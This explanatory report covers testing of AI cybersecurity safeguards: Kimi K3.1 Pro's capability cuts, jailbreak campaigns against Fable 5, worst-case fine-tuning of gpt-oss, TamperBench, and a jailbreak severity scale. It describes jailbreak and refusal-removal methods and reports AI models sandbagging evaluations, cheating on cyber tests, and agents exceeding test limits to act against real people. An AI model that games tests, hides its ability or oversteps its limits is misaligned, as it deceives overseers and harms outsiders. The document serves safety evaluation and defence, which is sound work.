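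The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws grew with this training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the increase to security content in the general data it used midway through training and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. For the open release, Moonshot removed both but kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing, with the usual protections switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

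| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts reduced the new training's gain in K3's score from 57.2 points to 47.7, so the released model kept about five-sixths of the gain.

The same figures mean that the failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. That could matter to an attacker who has to exploit one particular flaw, but it matters much less to one with a choice of targets. If success on one flaw were independent of success on another, an attacker who could try two would exploit at least one 96% of the time with the released model and 99% of the time with the uncut one.

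The cuts may have removed so little because exploiting a flaw draws on many ordinary programming skills, such as reading unfamiliar code, following data through a program and working out why an attempt failed. A model that gets better at these may become better at hacking without doing any hacking exercises. K3 may also have already had a good deal of security knowledge from its original pretraining, which Moonshot's later cuts couldn't remove, and the new training may have taught it to use that knowledge better. Or the cuts may have missed some of the material.

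Moonshot's comparison can't separate these explanations. But the score more than doubled even though the company had removed the security tasks it could identify, so general ability probably explains much of the increase. A cleaner test would be to pretrain a large model without security material, but few organisations could afford that.

The released model remained strong at ordinary coding. Moonshot reports 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Keeping that ability may have limited how much hacking skill could be removed. A developer could presumably remove more by also removing skill at debugging or systems programming, but few programmers would want the resulting model.

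Moonshot wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, not to make the model harmless. By its own figures, it succeeded. The uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's open model by about five points, and the released version scored about five points below it. Maier adds that Moonshot defends the release partly by arguing that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that seldom gets a security review.

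Outside tests show that the released model is highly capable at cyberattacks. NIST reports that its predecessor, Kimi K3, reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level, although neither model completed the hardest network. Five months after Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to vetted organisations only, anyone could download a model that did about as well on these tests.

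### Why biology may be easier to separate

Much of the knowledge needed to misuse biology consists of specific experimental findings, such as how a given virus behaves, which a model can't readily work out from a chemistry textbook. Papers on the subject also use a distinctive vocabulary, so a list of technical terms can find many of them.

Hacking depends more on method. The program under attack contains much of the information an attacker needs, and a model can test an idea on a computer within seconds. Testing a guess about a virus takes a laboratory and perhaps weeks. A capable model can therefore make up for missing security texts through practice, which is much harder for missing virology texts. Attack and defence also overlap heavily in computing, and *Open Technical Problems* treats as an open question whether filtering can limit attack without harming defence.

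The contrast between *Deep Ignorance* and K3.1 Pro seems to support this view, but the two cases differ in timing and model size as well as subject. O'Brien and colleagues filtered small models' data from the start of pretraining, while Moonshot made its cuts late in the development of a very large model. Roland and colleagues tested both virology and cybersecurity and could disable the targeted capabilities. But a model with 5 billion parameters is almost certainly too small to write serious exploits, so their results can't show whether that skill would come back at a larger scale.

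The good results in biology also come mostly from tests of factual recall. Planning an experiment or working out why it failed takes general scientific reasoning, which a model may learn from other training, much as it learns hacking from coding. Anthropic's virus-shell test supports this. Filtering could remove facts about dangerous viruses but leave a model very good at using them when it gets them.

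### Supplying what is missing

The main objection to filtering is that a user can give the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. An AI agent with web search could find such summaries itself.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could read the source directly, so the model would probably add little. Their test is consistent with this reply. They designed the questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them with the summary in hand, so the test showed only that the models could read the summary.

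The reply is less convincing for a model that can combine dozens of papers, notice where they conflict and correct the user's mistakes, because people who could find all the papers might still be unable to do those things. As models get better at working with unfamiliar material, gaps in their knowledge will probably provide less protection.

The researchers also tried to fill the gap with misinformation by mixing false biology documents into the last phase of training. This didn't help, and further training on such documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false biology made them better at guessing the answers.

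A company that hosts its model can benefit from the model's ability to use supplied knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could connect the model to a database of dual-use knowledge only for trusted users. This would serve some of the same purposes as a credentialed module, and the company could correct or withdraw the database without retraining the model.

With open weights, anyone who can afford the fine-tuning can also use it to put the missing material back. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so the risk from them is concentrated among well-resourced groups. For a model the size of K3.1 Pro, these requirements are a real obstacle to a lone attacker. But if one well-resourced group restores the capability and publishes the new weights, nobody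 else has to repeat the training.

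## How do testers find out whether safeguards can be bypassed?

Testers can examine three things about a restricted model: what it can do with its safeguards off, whether the safeguards withstand attacks by prompting, and whether they withstand changes to the weights. A model can look safe on one of these tests and unsafe on another. Fable 5's safeguards have resisted most attacks by prompting, but the model behind them is as capable as Mythos 5. When OpenAI retrained its open-weight model gpt-oss to stop refusing, the refusals almost disappeared, but the company judged that the model wasn't capable enough to be a serious danger.

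The tests need different kinds of access, and they stop for different reasons. (A red team is a group that simulates attacks on a system to find its weaknesses.)

| Test | Who usually runs it | Access needed | What it measures | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Developers, government institutes | The model with safeguards off | The best the model can do on hard tasks | When a set number of attempts or turns runs out |
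| Fixed set of prompts | Developers, testing companies | Ordinary use of the model | How often it gives harmful help or refuses harmless requests | After the last prompt |
| Bug bounty | Outsiders who earn a reward for success | The guarded model, on the organiser's platform | Whether anyone finds a bypass | When the competition closes |
| Expert red team | Government institutes, specialist firms | The guarded model, often before release | How far skilled attackers get, and how quickly | When the agreed time runs out |
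| Worst-case fine-tuning | The developer | The weights and a lot of computing power | How dangerous an attacker could make the model | When more training stops helping or the budget runs out |
| Tampering benchmark | Anyone with the weights | The weights and some computing power | Whether refusals survive changes to the model | After a planned number of training runs |

### With the safeguards off

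Capability tests measure what a model could do if its safeguards failed. Anthropic ran its main cybersecurity tests on Mythos 5 with all safeguards off. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known V8 flaws into exploits. A program checks for 16 signs of progress, from causing a crash to running code of the attacker's choosing. Mythos 5 achieved 78% of them, compared with 40% for Opus 4.8.

Anthropic then repeated the test with Fable 5's safeguards on. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. The benchmark's requests are undisguised, so this result shows that the classifiers can recognise open exploit work, but not how well they perform against someone trying to fool them.

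Since Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 gives a rough idea of what an attacker would gain from a complete bypass. The gap depends heavily on the test. When Anthropic asked the models to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce a known flaw from a description, the scores were 83.8% and 78.1%, so someone who looked only at that test might conclude that the safeguards were protecting very little.

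A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the tester may not have brought out the model's full ability, a problem AI researchers call weak elicitation. In one version of ExploitBench, the software told Mythos 5 to keep trying whenever it gave up early, which raised its average from 10.44 signs of progress to 10.75. That gain is small, but other changes could matter more. AISI tested early versions of Mythos 5 on simulated networks and said that letting the model process more text would probably have improved its results. Mythos 5 completed an attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts but never completed one on a simulated industrial control system. AISI drew no strong conclusion from the failures on the control system. That caution seems right, because Mythos Preview had managed the same attack three times in ten.

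A model might also do badly on purpose. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when researchers pushed it to, could underperform on tests without its monitors noticing. That doesn't mean Astra does this unprompted, and Anthropic's monitoring found no instance of deliberate underperformance in Mythos 5. But the ability weakens any argument that a model must be safe because it failed a capability test. Scores can also be too high. In July 2026, AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cybersecurity capability tests, so some successes may not reflect the skill being tested.

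These tests can be dangerous. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that AI agents went beyond the limits of a test after AISI had disabled some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards and given the agents internet access. AISI says the agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI stopped the tests, isolated the affected systems and cut off access to the models. Testers who need a model without safeguards therefore also need somewhere secure to run it, which limits how many organisations can do this work.

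### Attacking Fable 5 with prompts

To test the safeguards, Anthropic wrote a series of realistic attack tasks, such as exploiting a flaw, creating ransomware or taking over a system. It chose tasks that the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so if nobody could get Fable 5 to do one, the likely reason would be the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. However, these tasks provide less evidence about whether an attacker could access the skills that only a Mythos-level model has.

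Anthropic distinguishes between jailbreaks that unblock one task and universal jailbreaks, which unblock most or all cybersecurity tasks at once. Universal jailbreaks worry Anthropic more because the attacker doesn't have to start again for each new task. Anthropic aimed for the safeguards to survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", but didn't expect them to be perfect.

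By the launch in June 2026, several groups had tried:

| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two single-task jailbreaks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack and about five on another | Exploited a Firefox flaw and completed several simpler tasks |
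| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of short tasks |
| AISI | Fable 5's final launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single requests, then parts of longer attacks |

None of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic announced at launch that its bug bounty had produced none in over 1,000 hours. That figure appears to come from the public competition, in which people attacked Opus 4.8. The classifier was the same as Fable 5's, but Anthropic had to train a separate version of the probe that reads activity inside the model for Opus 4.8. The competition is therefore good evidence about the general design of the safeguards but somewhat weaker evidence about Fable 5.

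The bounty's rules also barred participants from connecting their own software to the model through the API, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and from rewinding a conversation after a block. Anthropic's automated attacker, a version of Opus 4.7 without safeguards, could rewind or start over repeatedly within its limit. It completed 73% of the short tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. Anthropic plays down the 5% result because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses, but it shows that the safeguards could fail under a persistent automated attack.

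Ready-made attacks were much less successful. An outside partner, which Anthropic doesn't name, tried harmful single requests on Fable 5 with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of the requests. AISI's red team developed its own jailbreak within a few hours and got answers to single requests about finding and exploiting flaws. Developers can train their classifiers on public attacks, so a test that uses only those attacks is a poor guide to what a skilled team could invent.

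AISI spent about two more days extending its jailbreak to longer tasks in which the model uses software tools. It sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row but couldn't reliably get it through a complete attack. Anthropic described this as progress towards a universal jailbreak. AISI was still working on the jailbreak when Anthropic released the model.

AISI's record gives some reason to expect that it would eventually succeed. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, says that within six months some models went from resisting a universal jailbreak for 10 minutes to resisting for seven hours, but that his team still broke every system it tested (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*). Computer Weekly and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describe the same pattern. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British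 lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI warns against using the time it spent on Fable 5 to compare that model with others, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

Davies also reports that a model's scores on capability benchmarks explain only about 10% of the variation in how well models resist jailbreaks, so developers can't assume that a more capable model will be better at spotting attacks. They have to build the safeguards and test them directly.

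Testing of Fable 5 continued after the launch. Anthropic said that the US government, AISI, private firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours testing it in total. At the end of June, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak, although Amazon researchers had by then reported a narrower bypass. In September, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This does not rule out a broad jailbreak, which could get a lower severity rating if it was hard to use or find.

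### What 1,000 failures prove

Suppose that testers make 1,000 attempts to jailbreak a model and all of them fail. If every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, p, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 1,000 times. The largest success rate that would still produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time is given by:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

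The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.3%. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of failures, so 2,000 failures would put the rate below about 0.15%.

If the true rate were 0.3%, another 1,000 attempts would still have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Even at a true rate of 0.1%, the original test would have a 37% chance of producing no successes, and the next 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

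Real attempts also aren't independent. Suppose ten people each try 100 variations on a different idea, and all variations on an idea succeed or fail together. The 1,000 attempts then amount to ten trials, and ten failures can't rule out a success rate of 26% for the next new idea. The public bounty's 100,000 attempts probably contained far fewer than 100,000 ideas.

People also learn from earlier attempts, including failed ones. AISI's red team went from single answers to partial attacks in about two days because it built on what had already worked. Its chance of success was presumably rising, so a run of early failures would have been weak evidence about its later attempts. A jailbreak may also work repeatedly once found, including for other people, so the time it takes to find the first reliable method matters more to an attacker than the success rate per attempt.

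The same calculation works roughly for time instead of attempts. If testers find no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, the true rate could still be about one every 334 hours. Ten people working full time would put in 334 hours in just over four working days. The result is therefore consistent with Anthropic's aim of surviving several days of expert attack, but it can't support a much stronger claim. The estimate may also be too generous to the safeguards, because an hour of work by an occasional bounty hunter is probably less effective than an hour by AISI's red team.

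The clean results are still useful, because if Fable 5's safeguards had been easy to defeat, 2,000 submissions to the private bounty would almost certainly have revealed it. The results are much less convincing as evidence that the safeguards are strong.

### The same prompts for every model

Bug bounties are a poor way to compare models, because different people attack each one for different lengths of time. In September 2026, Scale, a company that tests AI models for developers and other clients, instead gave six models the same 1,849 prompts. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reported the results in November.

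People wrote the prompts, which cover eight kinds of attacker skill and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. An AI judge counted an answer as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. An open-weight model performed worst, with violations on 44% of the prompts (more than 800). Every leading closed model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1% (at most 18 prompts).

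Scale scores the request and the answer separately, a method it also uses when people test a model. A grader first rates how harmful the request is without seeing the answer, because the answer can make the request look more or less malicious than it is. The grader then judges how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user who gets working code only has to find a target, while one who gets an explanation must also write the code.

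The same answer can therefore be acceptable or not depending on the request. If the security engineer with the newly installed patch asks how to protect a server and the model includes working attack code unasked, the model fails, even though the engineer did nothing wrong. If the engineer asks for the attack code and explains that it is for a test, Scale ignores the explanation and scores the request on what it asks for, because attackers invent cover stories.

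Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure. Scale writes the same topic in four ways, with different levels of risk, and checks whether the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. This matters because a test that counts only violations would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything. The 44% and 1% figures are violation rates, so they don't show which of the six models was most useful to defenders.

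The results also don't show how the models would stand up to a determined attacker, because each prompt was a single message that nobody revised after a refusal. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing a model the way attackers use it, as an agent that writes and runs code, and having cybersecurity experts judge what it builds. A model that scored below 1% on the fixed prompts could do much worse under those conditions. The large gap between the open-weight model and the best closed ones probably reflects a real difference, but the test is much better at finding weak safeguards than at ranking strong ones.

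### Worst-case training of gpt-oss

All of these prompt tests may be irrelevant for an open-weight model, because an attacker can retrain it instead of looking for a prompt that gets past its safeguards.

OpenAI faced this problem before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two versions, as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's training tools, which were better than most attackers would have.

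The testers began by training the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. This clear failure of the refusals was not surprising. The more important question for the release was what the model could do without them.

In separate experiments, the researchers then trained it to be as good as possible at biology and at hacking. Its biology scores rose considerably, partly because it now answered questions it had refused before. It beat OpenAI's o3 model by one point on one of the company's own four tests and did worse on the other three. On four outside tests, run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It still fell far short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

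The hacking training achieved very little. The model improved slightly on professional-level practice challenges, but within the margin of error. On the simulated networks, neither it nor o3 completed any attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues suggest two reasons. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its mistakes were also general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach, which more hacking practice didn't fix.

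OpenAI considers a model's biology capability "High" if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded the retrained model didn't reach the High level in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI also found that other open-weight models already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Both findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

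Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they might have underestimated the danger. Their training data were fairly small and left out some skills, and they gave the model only basic tools. They also didn't restore the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training. But they didn't retrain the rival open-weight models either, so the comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

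An attacker can also try more often. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching public source code for flaws could fail that often without being noticed, but each try against a live system would risk setting off an alarm.

The study is now mostly out of date as a measure of what open-weight models can do. Its conclusion depended on the model being too weak to pose much danger even with its refusals removed. That argument doesn't work for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well at cyberattacks as Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. The method is still useful, and becomes more useful as models improve, because a developer that publishes a strong model without this kind of test doesn't know how dangerous a modified version could be.

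### TamperBench

OpenAI's study measured how capable one retrained model could become. TamperBench, a public set of tests and software, measures whether many models' refusals survive tampering. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of one Llama model to which other researchers had added defences against tampering.

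The researchers changed each model in nine ways, some malicious and some meant to be harmless. Because an attack could fail just from poor settings, they tried 40 set-ups for each combination of model and attack and kept the one that weakened the model's refusals the most.

They also required the model to stay useful, meaning that its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning could fall by no more than 10%. Without that rule, some attacks produced models that agreed to everything but could give little useful help. One Qwen model's score, for example, fell from 59% to 18%. Li and colleagues use a similar rule for unlearning. Neither rule accounts for an attacker who wants only one narrow skill.

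TamperBench scores harmful answers from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is. At least one attack pushed every model above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. In a smaller trial, two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, were about as easy to tamper with as the smaller ones.

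The added defences helped very little. One of them, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also badly damaged the model. Before any attack, the defended model scored about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the original, though some of that loss came from answering in the wrong format. The researchers then applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood the full range of attacks while keeping the model useful.

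Some defences did better against a deliberately weakened attack. One called Booster reduced a Qwen model's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 once the researchers had adjusted its settings. On a Llama model, it reduced the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. A defence like this might be worth having against a half-hearted attempt, but it wouldn't stop anyone prepared to try a stronger attack.

TamperBench tests refusals, so its results don't apply directly to models that never learned the dangerous material, such as the filtered models O'Brien and colleagues trained. A high score also shows only that the model will try to help with something harmful. Its answers may be convincing but wrong, so testers need a separate capability test to find out whether the help is any good.

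Hossain and colleagues also point to a pattern in earlier research. People who design defences often report that their models resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but the best of these defences typically last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. One reason may be that even honest designers stop looking once their own attacks fail, while an independent tester has every reason to continue.

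### Limited time, by invitation

Developers of closed models have the same conflict of interest, and outsiders are less able to check their work. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 itself. It also decides which outsiders get access before release, to which version and for how long.

Testing periods tend to be short. AISI described its tests of Fable 5 as interim results from a "compressed testing window". Attackers have as long as the model stays available, and they can learn from one another. The developer can also improve its safeguards, which may stop an old jailbreak from working. Trajectory Labs developed its Firefox attack on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to make it work on the launch version. An old test result can therefore overstate or understate how well the current safeguards work. OpenAI repeats old jailbreaks on its new models. This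 is a sensible way to check whether mistakes it fixed have returned, but it can't reveal a method that nobody has tried yet.

A red team that works with the developer can test the final safeguards before the public sees them. The developer can also switch the safeguards off to check whether an attack failed because it was blocked or because the model lacked the ability. Davies told The New York Times, in the article that The Star carried, that companies try to fix the problems his team reports and then respond to the team. Anthropic published AISI's partial success in its system card, although it could have quoted only the more flattering results.

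An institute that depends on a company's goodwill for early access may hesitate to demand more time or publish embarrassing findings, though there is no public evidence that this has happened with AISI. Open-weight models avoid the problem because anyone can test them without permission. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists this as one of their benefits, and adds that red teams can use the same tools as real attackers. Hossain and colleagues could test 21 models and publish unwelcome results about all of them, but nobody outside Anthropic could do the same with Fable 5's weights.

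Even an independent tester can't publish everything, since a working bypass is useful to attackers. The New York Times article in The Star describes Davies's team getting an AI system to explain how to make a lethal mixture at home, but does not name the system for safety reasons. Readers therefore can't tell which company's safeguards failed or whether it has since fixed them.

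## How serious is a particular bypass?

According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Every guarded model therefore has some jailbreak, and the discovery of one is a poor guide to how much danger it creates.

People also use the word for harmless tricks, such as getting a Claude model to reveal its system prompt (the instructions it receives before a conversation). Anthropic doesn't try to prevent this and publishes those instructions itself.

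### What the jailbreak unlocks

Getting Fable 5 to answer a cybersecurity request that its classifiers would normally block gives an attacker very little if the request is probably harmless and the classifiers block it only as a safety margin. The answer might list the services running on a public website, which a free scanner could also find.

A jailbreak that unlocks one harmful behaviour is more worrying. It might get the model to write an exploit for one kind of flaw, but not to help the attacker move from the first compromised machine to the next. The attacker then needs another jailbreak, another tool or their own skill to continue.

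A universal jailbreak removes that obstacle. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques.

A screenshot of one forbidden answer can't show which kind of jailbreak produced it. To find out, testers have to try the same technique on other tasks and check the quality of the answers. A jailbreak's classification can also change as people improve the technique, as AISI's red team did with its jailbreak of Fable 5.

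### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The aim was to let developers and governments discuss a jailbreak in consistent terms. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale takes its inspiration from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. It has four axes:

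| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far one success takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools can do the same, or only an expert could tell the good outputs from the bad | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds an expert up |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different tasks |
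| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain measures how much hacking expertise a bypass provides, and ease of weaponization measures how little expertise in prompting AI models it requires. A jailbreak that takes dozens of skilled attempts each time but then produces an exploit few professionals could write scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

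The scorer starts with capability gain, which runs from 0 to 4. If it is 0, the jailbreak is CJS-0, or "Informational", however broad, easy and well known it is. Otherwise the scorer adds up the four scores to get an initial level. Above CJS-0, the levels are Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) and Critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If each were five times as serious, a Critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a Low one.

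The scorer may then use judgement to raise the level but never to lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- The jailbreak has produced something severe enough to need a response by itself, such as a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.
- The developer can't fix it soon, because it exploits a fundamental ability of the model.
- It links up with other unresolved jailbreaks, and the combined risk is materially worse.

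### Log4Shell, then and now

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to record their activity. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on an enormous number of servers. Anthropic uses Log4Shell in three hypothetical scoring examples.

In two of the examples, someone jailbreaks an AI model in December 2021 and the model finds Log4Shell. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find the flaw then, so the jailbreak gives an attacker something valuable and gets a more severe rating. In the remaining example, someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

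The model behaves essentially the same way in each case, but the baseline, which is what an attacker could do without the jailbreak, has changed. That baseline rises as other tools improve. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to searches for flaws when deciding what Fable 5's classifiers should block.

This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. Stopping one model from finding Log4Shell today would protect almost nobody. But a rating can go out of date within months, and a lower rating doesn't mean attackers have become less dangerous. For example, the release of the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro reduced what an attacker could gain by jailbreaking Fable 5 for some network attacks, because it gave everyone a similar capability.

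### Which tools belong in the baseline?

Log4Shell is easy to rate because ordinary scanners detect it. For a newer flaw, the rating may depend on which tools the scorer chooses for comparison. Anthropic's examples are scanners, fuzzers (programs that feed software unusual inputs to make it fail), public exploit frameworks and "comparable publicly deployed resources". Anthropic also counted weaker AI models in an earlier outline of the scale, which mattered in the dispute over Amazon's finding about Fable 5.

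Judging how serious a bypass is requires comparing how often the jailbroken model and other models succeed, not just whether they can. Suppose a jailbroken model finds a flaw in one of every two attempts and a weaker model finds it in one of every 200. An attacker using the weaker model needs 100 times as many attempts on average. The weaker model may also look better than it is if testers who already know about the flaw point the model to the right file. A fair comparison would give both models the same information and the same budget.

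It's also unclear whether the baseline should include what other models can do only when jailbroken. If it does, two companies with equally weak safeguards could each point to the other's model and score their own jailbreak as zero. The obvious remedy is to exclude any capability that requires a jailbreak, but the draft doesn't include such a rule.

Another difficulty is that the scale, unlike OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, gives more weight to helping experts than to helping novices. A jailbreak that let thousands of beginners carry out ordinary ransomware attacks could do a lot of damage, even though experienced criminals would learn nothing from it. Such a jailbreak might still get a high total from its scores for breadth, ease and discoverability, but only if the scorer gave it at least one point for capability gain.

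### One severe flaw or many small steps

Adding the scores can also make a narrow but severe jailbreak look minor. Suppose that all four axes run from 0 to 4, and compare two invented jailbreaks:

| Invented jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds one unknown, critical flaw in widely used server software | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Helps slightly with many routine hacking tasks, and is already online | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

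The routine jailbreak scores more than twice as high overall, but most security teams would probably worry more about the unknown flaw. The mismatch arises partly because breadth doesn't measure how many computers are at risk. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, even if millions of machines have that vulnerability. For example, a jailbreak that could find only Log4Shell in 2021 would have scored zero.

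Anthropic addresses this by letting the scorer raise the level, and its example of a critical flaw in widely used software fits this case almost exactly. That should work if the scorer recognises how serious the flaw is and is willing to act on it. A firmer rule would be to rate any jailbreak with the maximum capability gain as at least High.

Minor jailbreaks can also be serious in combination. For example, an attacker might have a separate jailbreak for each step of a four-step attack, each of which works half the time. If the attacker can retry each step until it works, the attack takes eight attempts on average. Each jailbreak might be rated Low by itself, but together they do much of what a universal jailbreak would.

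The scorer can raise the level for this reason too, but has to know about the other jailbreaks, which is unlikely if they affect four different companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that the non-disclosure agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes for biological, chemical and similar weapons leave it unclear whether a researcher may tell a second company about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models. Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no such agreement, and researchers may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies, although Anthropic doesn't pay them for it.

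The draft doesn't explain whether a scorer can raise a jailbreak's score if it stopped at zero. This matters because a step that adds nothing by itself could still complete a dangerous combination.

### The developer as judge

Developers usually grade reports about their own models, often against criteria that outsiders can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Developers may also worry about lawsuits, because a written record of a risk could later help someone prove negligence.

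The ban on lowering a computed level offers some protection, because a developer can't calculate that a jailbreak is High and then call it Medium. But if the developer also assigns the four scores, it can get a lower level by choosing a more generous baseline. A one-point change matters most at the bottom of the capability axis. If the invented routine jailbreak scored 0 instead of 1 for capability gain, it would be rated CJS-0 despite its original total of 12.

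Published criteria make this harder to hide because outsiders can check the reasoning. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale partly for that reason, but they also want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. A company would need its leadership's approval to override the expert, and the override would appear in published statistics.

For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, alert every affected company and government body at once, and let researchers publish after a reasonable time for repairs. Software security has had a similar institution, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to that centre. The tool still depends on AI companies choosing to take part.

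### Other ways to keep score

Resilient Cyber says that many organisations used CVSS scores to decide which software flaws to fix first, although the scores didn't reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system mattered. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since replaced its CVSS-based repair rules with a method based on more of the circumstances.

Resilient Cyber sees a similar gap in the CJS scale, which doesn't consider what the jailbroken model is connected to. A customer-service chatbot can do much less damage than a model that controls a company's live systems. This objection is strongest when an attacker hijacks someone else's model, and weaker when attackers jailbreak a model through their own account, since they can then connect it to whatever tools they like.

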